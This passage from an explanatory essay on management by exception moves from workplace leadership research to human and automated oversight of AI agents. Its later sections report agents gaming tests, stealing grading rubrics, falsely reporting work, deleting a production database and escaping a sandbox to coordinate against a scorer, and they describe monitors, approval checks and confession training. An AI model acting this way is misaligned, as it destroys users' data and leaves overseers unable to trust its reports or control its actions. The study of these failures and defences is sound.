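Many later studies combine passive management by exception and absent leadership into one measure, "passive leadership", as Lab Manager's *SIOP Member's Research Investigates the Detrimental Effects of Passive Leadership* explains. This makes it impossible to tell whether the harm comes from leaders who act late or never act. Judge and Piccolo's averages suggest that never acting is worse.

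Mathieu and Gilbreath found similar results when they surveyed 937 employees of police, public service, non-profit and construction organisations about their supervisors and how often stress distracted them at work. In all four groups, absent leadership was more strongly linked to this distraction than any other style. Employees with absent leaders also reported more psychological distress and a worse balance between work and private life, and these two factors statistically accounted for part of the link.

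An employee under stress may also judge a supervisor more harshly, but Mathieu and Gilbreath cite a 2015 study by Anders Skogstad and colleagues that followed employees over time. In that study, tyrannical leadership predicted a fall in job satisfaction over six months, but only absent leadership predicted one over two years.

One explanation is that employees without guidance do not know what their job is. Smith School of Business' *How Passive Leaders Undermine Employee Well-Being* describes research that linked passive leaders to conflicting, unclear and excessive demands on employees, and to mental fatigue. Another explanation is that leaders who use passive management by exception speak up only when something has gone wrong, so their followers never hear anything good. Jens Rowold and Wolff Schlotz suggested this in 2009, when they found more chronic stress among these leaders' followers.

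### Close monitoring in dangerous work

Close monitoring should be easiest to justify where a missed problem can injure someone. Lyubykh, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Leadership and Workplace Safety*, combined 194 samples totalling 104,364 people. A summary from their university's Haskayne School of Business, *When safety is at stake, clarity and context seem to matter more* (2022), reports that passive leadership was associated with less compliance with safety rules and more injuries. Task-oriented leadership contributed most to safety overall, and contributed even more where employees thought the risks were high. The Haskayne team suggests that task-oriented leadership gives people clarity, so the result does not isolate the effect of monitoring mistakes. Lyubykh and colleagues also found signs that journals had published favourable results more readily, and that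 measuring leadership and safety by the same method had affected the correlations.

In the meta-analysis *Safety leadership*, Clarke (2013) found that active transactional leadership, which combines contingent reward with active management by exception, was important for getting people to follow safety rules. Transformational leadership mattered more for getting them to take part in improving safety. An active leader can check whether workers are wearing helmets, but depends on them to mention dangers that no rule covers.

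Two individual studies of the active form disagree. In *Contextualizing leadership*, Guediri, Clarke and O'Connor (2017) found that the active form was more strongly linked with taking part in safety, and with helpful behaviour beyond the formal job, among employees who thought an accident was likely than among those who thought one unlikely. Employees who feel at risk may see a supervisor's corrections as help, while others may see them only as interference.

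Mattson Molnar and colleagues got a much less favourable result from 269 workers at a Swedish paper company. Workers who said their managers focused on mistakes and deviations reported more minor injuries, with a correlation of 0.23. They were also slightly less ready to take the initiative on safety, for example by stopping a colleague doing something dangerous. The study found no clear link between this management style and major injuries, which were rare, or obeying safety rules.

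The survey also covered injuries that workers had not reported to the company, so the link between close monitoring and injuries was not simply due to better reporting. But the injuries may have led to the monitoring. Suppose the depot manager closely watches ten accident-prone depots and leaves the other ten alone. His attention reduces accidents at the first ten from eight a year each to six, while the others have three each. A survey would find twice as many accidents at the depots he watches, even though he prevents twenty a year there. Mattson Molnar and colleagues could not rule out this explanation, but thought it more likely that leadership had affected safety. They suggest that workers under a controlling manager may stop feeling responsible for safety and take more risks when he is away.

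They also acknowledge that the questionnaire may capture only the unpleasant side of monitoring. Their survey separately asked about managers who talk to workers about safety on the job, praise safe work, and keep track of routine problems as well as major ones. Workers with such managers followed the rules more closely and took more initiative, though they did not report fewer injuries. In a 2016 study they cite, training increased leaders' helpful monitoring and reduced the negative kind, and these changes were associated with a better safety climate. The way a manager monitors may therefore matter as much as whether the manager monitors at all.

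### What a reporting system can use

The questionnaire mixes together who looks for a problem and how soon somebody responds. Separating the two makes these findings more useful to someone designing a reporting system.

| Arrangement at the delivery firm | Who looks for the problem | When the manager can act |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers complain about brakes | Nobody in particular | After a driver notices and decides to speak |
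| A clerk compares spending with the budget | The clerk | Up to a month or more after the spending |
| A mechanic tests vans at random | The mechanic | Possibly before the brakes fail |

Under absent leadership, the system fails after exceptions have been reported. If drivers report 40 faults in a month and the manager responds to only 25, 15 vans still need attention. A list of exceptions does not normally show whether anyone acted on them. The firm could record the time of each response and send any fault that has waited more than a day to another manager. Repairs would then depend less on the first manager, though this would not make him a better leader.

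Other findings concern the relationship between the manager and his staff, and would not apply to a brake sensor. Drivers may become less careful if somebody checks on them every day, or hide a fault if the last one led to a reprimand. When they supply the information, their feelings about the manager therefore affect what he learns. The manager can act on Rowold and Schlotz's suggestion by also telephoning depots with unusually good results.

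## People who supervise machines and AI agents by exception

An employee who was reprimanded for reporting one fault may hide the next. Automatic warnings, such as those from a brake sensor, avoid this problem, but somebody still has to notice them and know how to respond. People did this job in radar stations, refineries and cockpits for decades before anyone supervised an AI agent, and psychologists found that they often did it badly, even when they were trying hard.

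### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could look for submarines before he began to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a test he published in 1948. For two hours, men watched a pointer move round a blank clock face, one step a second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and the men had to press a key. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the next three.

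A double jump was easy to see and the men had nothing else to do, but only 48 of about 7,200 jumps were double. Mackworth could prevent the decline by giving the men half an hour's rest after each half hour of watching, or by telling them each time whether they had caught the signal. People who oversee machinery seldom get such feedback, because a missed warning may have no visible effect for weeks.

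### What automation leaves to the operator

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that designers give operators the jobs people are worst at. Designers automate whatever they can specify in advance and leave operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it cannot cope. Mackworth's results suggest that operators will do the watching badly. To take over, they need skills that fade without practice and knowledge of what the process has just been doing, which is difficult to have when they have not been controlling it.

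In Garicano's model, the rare, hard problems also go to a superior, who is assumed to remain able to solve them. Bainbridge's argument gives reason to doubt that assumption. She also pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault as it develops. If a van on cruise control has a dragging brake, the engine works harder to hold the speed, and the driver notices nothing until the engine can no longer hold it.

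Early automated plants may have looked safer than they were, because their operators had learned the work by hand. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes Bainbridge's concern that such systems "are riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. The paper applies this concern to computer security, where agents may take over the entry-level tasks that beginners learn from.

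### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

Alarms save operators from watching every dial, just as exception reports save managers from reading every account. This system failed at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, and liquid built up behind it for hours until a pipe failed and the escaping vapour exploded. According to the official investigation, the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every two or three seconds. A later industry guide, EEMUA 191, classes up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes of an upset as manageable.

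*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, the HSE, says that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It adds that the control screens lacked the necessary overviews of the process, and that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

Many of the alarms may have been accurate. The problem was that each measurement had its own threshold, and a single fault can push hundreds of measurements past their thresholds at once. Raising every threshold would have delayed the first useful warning. The operators needed something closer to Harrison's single sheet, with the overall picture at the top and the causes below it.

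### Asking first or acting unless stopped

Aviation researchers distinguish two ways for a pilot to supervise a flight computer. Under management by consent, the computer proposes an action and waits for the pilot to agree. Under management by exception, it acts unless the pilot stops it. An inattentive pilot therefore delays a useful action under management by consent, but allows a harmful one under management by exception. Taylor's manager works by exception in the same sense, because his subordinates carry on unless he intervenes.

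Pilots surveyed by Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter generally preferred management by consent, though less so under time pressure. Olson and Sarter then tested it in a flight simulation with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, in an experiment published in 2001. The pilots had to decide whether to accept electronic instructions from air traffic control, some of which conflicted with the pilots' own goals or would have made the computer do something unexpected. Consent protects pilots only if they understand what they are agreeing to, and in the experiment they often agreed without noticing the conflict.

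### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents originally worked mostly by consent. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, showed the user each command or file change and waited for approval. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August.

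A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work, so they were willing to say no. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and they have less reason to object to a command that follows a plan they already agreed to.

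Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the researchers recorded whether the tester approved it. The researchers also gave the same commands to an automatic check. The table includes the published counts and the remaining counts, calculated from them by subtraction.

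| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automatic check caught 89%. The testers also got worse over time, as Mackworth's observers had, rejecting about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of this drop could reflect differences between testers, since those who clicked through quickly may have seen more prompts.

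The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so they were probably less careful than an engineer guarding his employer's customer database would be. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that the automatic check worked. But the gap is very large, and users had already been avoiding the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

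### When another model does the checking

Anthropic offered the automatic check as a preview in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on several plans in August. A separate AI model reviews each action that could do serious harm. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing records. The agent chose a role with full administrative control, and the check caught the mismatch.

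Like anyone setting a threshold, the designers had to trade off false alarms against misses. A quick first review wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the cases in which an agent had overstepped. Adding a second, slower review of the flagged actions reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

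When the check blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer route without involving the user. The user gets control back after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would add up to twenty after about 5,000 actions. The user would then have to start approving commands in the middle of a job he had not been following, which is the situation Bainbridge described.

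Escalation could nevertheless make people more attentive by sending them fewer harmless cases. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the check catches 89% of these and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest. In 100,000 actions, it flags 89 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. Almost one in five flagged actions is therefore dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 overall. Seeing only the flagged actions may keep a person alert, but they cannot catch the 11 dangerous actions that the check allowed.

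The testers' results suggest that he would not have caught many of those anyway. The testers rejected only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Having a person review every command as well would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their own approval method and an AI model judged the harm.

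### How experienced users supervise

People also move from approving each action to intervening by exception as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does from a user's message until it next stops.

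Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. That is plausible, but an agent that does not pause for approval may also take longer turns, which give the user more time to interrupt. Not every interruption is a correction, either. In about a third of cases, the user was supplying missing technical context or correcting the agent, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

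Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches, and most stops were not requests for permission. Like Toyota's stop cord, this system depends on whoever is doing the work to recognise a problem. Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

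Among business customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Management by exception is supposed to save people's attention for the difficult cases. However, approving every step of a long task is impractical, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone reviewed the finished work.

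### How much work still needs a person?

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, but that people remained involved and the research as a whole had not sped up significantly. Being involved can mean rewriting half a program or approving it at a glance. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports an earlier statement by Google that AI generates three quarters of its new code and human developers then review it, but review can also take very different amounts of work.

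*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own agents. Without human help, they finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at monitoring the training of new models but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models. In this case, the agents can do much of the kind of watching that bored Mackworth's observers, while engineers still get practice at the difficult coding. If agents learned to do most of the engineering too, engineers would lose that practice and Bainbridge's problem would return.

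### Does supervising agents wear down skill?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that this is already happening. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can review them, so users start to approve them by habit. They also do less of the work themselves and gradually lose the knowledge they would need to spot a mistake.

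Mitchell and her colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents will learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, and users will examine even less. They present this as a possibility and have not measured it.

Their article argues a position and reports no new experiment. The studies it cites support some steps of the argument better than others. In one, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This shows that people take shortcuts, but not that they have lost any skill. Another found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that task is very different from checking an agent's work.

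Stronger evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after doctors began to use AI that highlights possible growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may explain some of the difference. But the doctors were experienced, and the comparison covers only the three months on either side of the AI's introduction.

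Programmers may be at similar risk, since Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with it, according to an Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions. In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work to Claude, and some worried about losing the skills they needed to check the rest.

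Mitchell and colleagues recommend several remedies with precedents in older workplaces. Managers could plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches, as the foreman at Fitchburg did with defective steel balls. They could also schedule breaks and rotate people between tasks, which Mackworth's results support. Reviewers could do some work without AI and write down their own view before seeing the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the measurements could become surveillance and that reviewers may start working to satisfy the measure.

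### Fewer interventions, better results

Not all the evidence points to failing oversight. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. The rise in success suggests that the agent needed less help, rather than that people had stopped paying attention, though the success rate is a poor measure of rare, serious errors.

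### When should a person take over?

A company that wants people to step in only when necessary has to decide when an agent must stop. Published descriptions of agents offer little guidance. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents, 46 of them research papers and most of the rest technical and governance documents. They recorded which parts of the control system each document described clearly.

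| What the document described clearly | Documents out of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the agent uses its tools | 40 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| Where a person or rule can stop it | 6 |
| Checks independent of the agent | 4 |
| How to recover from a wrong action | 2 |
| How an affected person can challenge it | 1 |

Companies may have controls that they do not publish, so the table does not show how often agents run without them. Shi and DiFranzo also chose detailed technical documents, which makes the gaps more surprising. They argue that a record is no substitute for a well-placed stop. If an agent cancels a passenger's flight, a complete log will help an investigator later but will not get the passenger on board. They would concentrate checks before actions that are hard to reverse, involve high uncertainty, or affect someone other than the user.

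Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, use the agent's recent errors as the signal. In their model, each error makes further errors more likely for a while, because the agent goes on to use its own mistaken output. A simplified version of their formula is

current error rate = normal rate + the sum of what remains of each past error's effect

Suppose an agent normally makes 0.1 errors an hour, and each error raises the rate by 0.3, an increase that halves every hour. The rate is 0.4 just after an error, 0.25 an hour later, and about 0.14 after three hours. A person might therefore take control after an error and hand it back a few hours later. Each handover also has drawbacks, so switching after every small change in the rate would be wasteful.

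If an agent's errors come in clusters, a recent error is a reason to look more closely. This seems to contradict Deming's funnel experiment, where reacting to each error made the results worse. But each marble's random error was independent of the last, so it didn't help predict the next one.

Yan and colleagues found some evidence that errors cluster. In records of coding agents, a model that included earlier errors predicted the timing of later ones better than one that didn't. The test covered only 78 sessions with 52 errors, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. A second dataset, with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions, gave a similar result. The researchers tested the rule for switching control only in simulations, where it did better overall than leaving either the human or the AI permanently in charge.

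The rule also assumes that checking reduces later errors and that the supervisor learns of each error promptly. If error reports arrive late, errors can accumulate before anyone takes over. If some reports never arrive, the estimated error rate drifts back to normal, and the supervisor returns control to an agent that is still making mistakes.

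## What AI agents report and what they leave out

If an overseer hears about an agent's error, the first report usually comes from the agent that made it. Like a depot head, the agent has to recognise that something has gone wrong, report it, and stop at the limits it was given. Agents failed at all three in research and incidents from 2025 and 2026, at rates that vary greatly between models.

### What users complain about

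In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) at Georgia Tech and Microsoft looked for users' accounts of such failures in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They counted only problems with how an agent had handled a task, and excluded tasks that were too hard for it. They listed 23 kinds of failure and had a language model search the posts for them. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

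| Group | What the agent does | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | Runs on without progress, costs too much or stops too early | 29.0% |
| Adherence | Ignores instructions or departs from the agreed plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Gives a false account of its actions, tools, surroundings or sources | 17.3% |
| Limits of autonomy | Goes beyond the task, fails to ask permission or asks needlessly | 15.7% |
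| Social norms | Flatters, sounds too certain or gives in too easily | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information | Reveals private data | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | Passes the check but misses the purpose | 1.9% |

In 10.3% of the failures, the agent reported actions it had never taken. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise. Agents took serious steps without asking in 4.2% of the failures and asked unnecessarily in 1.2%. People are more likely to complain online about a deleted file than about a needless question, so asking too little may not be the more common mistake.

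The posts also describe only failures that somebody noticed. Mittal and her colleagues therefore showed written scenarios to 73 experienced users of AI agents. Each user judged five kinds of failure, saying whether they had encountered each one and rating how serious and how noticeable it was. The kinds that users considered most serious tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice (rank correlation −0.61). These included bypassing security controls and acting without permission. Only 5 of 17 users had encountered an agent that bypassed a security control, while 13 of 16 had encountered excessive flattery. Some of this difference may arise because flattery is very easy to notice.

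Before seeing the scenarios, the users had to recall a failure of their own. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific one, and none mentioned flattery. An overseer who sets thresholds from memory would therefore start from a poor sample of past failures.

### How often agents cheat

A test can give a better estimate, because the tester can see what the agent did. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

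| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Whoever gave it the task would have seen only that there was now enough space.

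The small differences in the table may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Chance cannot explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, although it also sells private tests to AI developers.

How often a model cheats also depends heavily on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 earlier models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found cheating rates from 0% to 13.9%. By contrast, MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one set of programming tasks. The model tried elaborate ways of stealing the grading rubric. Anthropic, the model's developer, found that it sometimes worked out which test it was taking,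 then found the answers online and decoded them.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models had to find a hidden sequence of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within set rules. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others. AISI had set up one test wrongly, which made it impossible to solve. The model being tested should have reported this as an exception, but instead it ran code on an outside internet service to try to break into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert.

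### Why an agent might hide a failure

Unlike an employee, an agent has no promotion to lose, but developers train models by rewarding answers that score well, and a grader can give a high score to an answer that only looks successful. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compared two closely related DeepSeek models and found that the one trained more heavily with such rewards cheated substantially more.

AISI asked models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or forbidden. The models did not consistently acknowledge their cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some described a forbidden action as allowed, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding. AISI also read the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. This reasoning often left out the cheating, but in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

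OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the model should have followed and assesses whether it followed each one. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer.

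*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training models to confess should work even if the grader is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader into accepting a false solution, so it gets more reward by cheating. A confession that falsely denies the cheating might also have a 50% chance of fooling the grader, but an honest one can point to the trick the model used, which is easy to verify. As long as the grader accepts honest confessions more than half the time, the model gets more reward by confessing truthfully.

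In one experiment, a weak grader judged both a model's main answers and its confessions. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, and it learned to put those numbers after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the grader caught fewer of these failures in the main answers, but the model eventually confessed nearly all of them.

American pilots who report a violation can at most avoid a penalty, whereas OpenAI's model keeps its reward for cheating and earns another for admitting it. If a delivery firm let its depot heads keep a bonus they had earned by hiding bills, and paid them a second one for admitting it, they would hide more bills. OpenAI accepts that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

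Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in an average of 4.4% of runs. That percentage counts all runs, including any in which the model followed its instructions. If the model broke its instructions in half the runs, it would have left about 9% of its failures unconfessed.

Almost all the unconfessed failures came from confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Confession training therefore helps models report mistakes more than it helps them recognise mistakes. Similarly, a nurse who has forgotten a patient's medicines may not know there is anything to report. Barak and colleagues add that a model might answer honestly about everything on the list but leave out a problem that nobody had thought to ask about. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept, and AISI's results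 show that self-reports from several leading models were still unreliable seven months later.

### The PocketOS database

Even an honest report can arrive too late. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database and the backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes the incident, based on an interview with the founder, Jeremy Crane, and his public account of it.

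The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token to do so and found one in an unrelated file. The token gave it full control over the company's data at Railway, the hosting provider, and the volume had the same name in the test system as in the real one. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. Nine seconds later the data was gone, and Crane began to get text messages because his systems were failing.

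Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules. His post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* says the agent listed the rules it had broken when he asked it to explain itself. The list shows that the agent could match its actions to the rules afterwards, but not why it had ignored them. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot, and notes that the company eventually recovered the data.

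TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. His argument is persuasive, because a rule in an agent's instructions works only if the agent follows it. A token without permission to delete volumes would have stopped the agent whether or not it understood the rule. Similarly, a bank that requires a second signature stops a depot head from overspending even if he ignores his written budget.

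Most failures do far less damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users have reported publicly. A language model classified 622 of the incidents as destructive and rated only 121 of the full set, or 3.4%, as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may be more likely to report dramatic incidents.

Newer models do not necessarily keep to their limits better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to block such attacks so it could see what the model would attempt without them.

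### Nine agents and no one responsible

Companies also divide large jobs among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

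No agent could both catch enough sepsis cases and stay within budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 patients to meet the first goal. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between missing cases and overspending, and teams tended to miss more cases than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was only about one point.

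Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the records of each run. The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When an agent did discover this, it was more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Each programmer was assigned one module, and no one was assigned the complete program. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

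The researchers then tried different ways of organising the team. The table shows how much each one improved the share of sepsis cases caught compared with an ordinary team, averaged across five models. The last column compares only runs that matched on whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Improvement (percentage points) | Improvement between similar runs |
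|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, and was responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Most of the lead's benefit disappears in the last column, which suggests that it came from more testing and fixing. The specification seems to have worked by making each programmer more cautious.

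In one arrangement, which closely resembled management by exception, every programmer had to report safety concerns to the project manager, who decided what to do. This did not close the gap on the sepsis task, probably because a duty to report concerns does little good when nobody runs the test that would raise them. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help either.

The explanation fits the sepsis task better than a second task, a program for recommending news articles. In the news task, testing and fixing consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models. Both tasks forced a choice between safety and business goals, and all the models came from Anthropic, so teams may behave differently on other tasks or with other companies' models.

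### How cheating spreads

Agents that see one another's work can also copy its faults. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

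Rejecting a cheat did little to prevent more cheating. Most agents copied a cheat labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. The habit also carried over to new problems, where agents had no teammates' work to look at. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one.

Airlines circulate accounts of near misses so that other crews will avoid similar incidents. If a firm gave its AI agents exception reports listing the cheats it had caught, some agents might use the reports as instructions for cheating.

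An incident in July 2026 suggests that such behaviour can arise without anyone arranging it. Faisal describes how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

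### Reading every step

Those messages also show one advantage agents have over employees as subordinates. A firm cannot record everything a depot head does, but it can log every command an agent runs and have another model read the whole log, including runs where nothing seemed to go wrong. Simon's argument about scarce attention applies much less to a model that reads for a manager.

AISI used such a monitor to find cheating, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it missed by testing it on examples that people had already found. AISI still treats the results as a minimum. NIST, the American standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its log-reading tool found, but warns that the tool may have missed others. Checking only the flagged cases removes false alarms but doesn't find missed cases, which was also true of the Army's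 review of its tank filters.

A firm also has to make sure the monitor covers every agent. The contents list of Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) includes a case from Anthropic's August 2026 report in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

METR reviewed that report in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had judged that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the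 public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A monitor might do better if it did not depend on what a model writes. Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a model, and some of their tools translate it into text, which could help when a model cheats without writing down any reasoning. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that such tools were forming the basis of monitors the company already used in its products and services, but that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

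### The same fault in every copy

The delivery firm's twenty depots each have a clerk who reads drivers' complaints and passes on the serious ones. Suppose each clerk has a 10% chance of failing to recognise a certain description of worn brakes. If the clerks' mistakes are independent, about two depots will overlook such complaints, and there is practically no chance that all twenty will. The manager may notice that two depots never report brake trouble while the other eighteen do.

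Now suppose the firm replaces the clerks with twenty copies of one agent, which also has a 10% chance of having this blind spot. On average, two depots still overlook the complaints, but now either all of them do or none does. If all of them do, the manager will learn nothing by comparing the depots, because they will all look equally safe. A monitor built on the same model might have the same blind spot.

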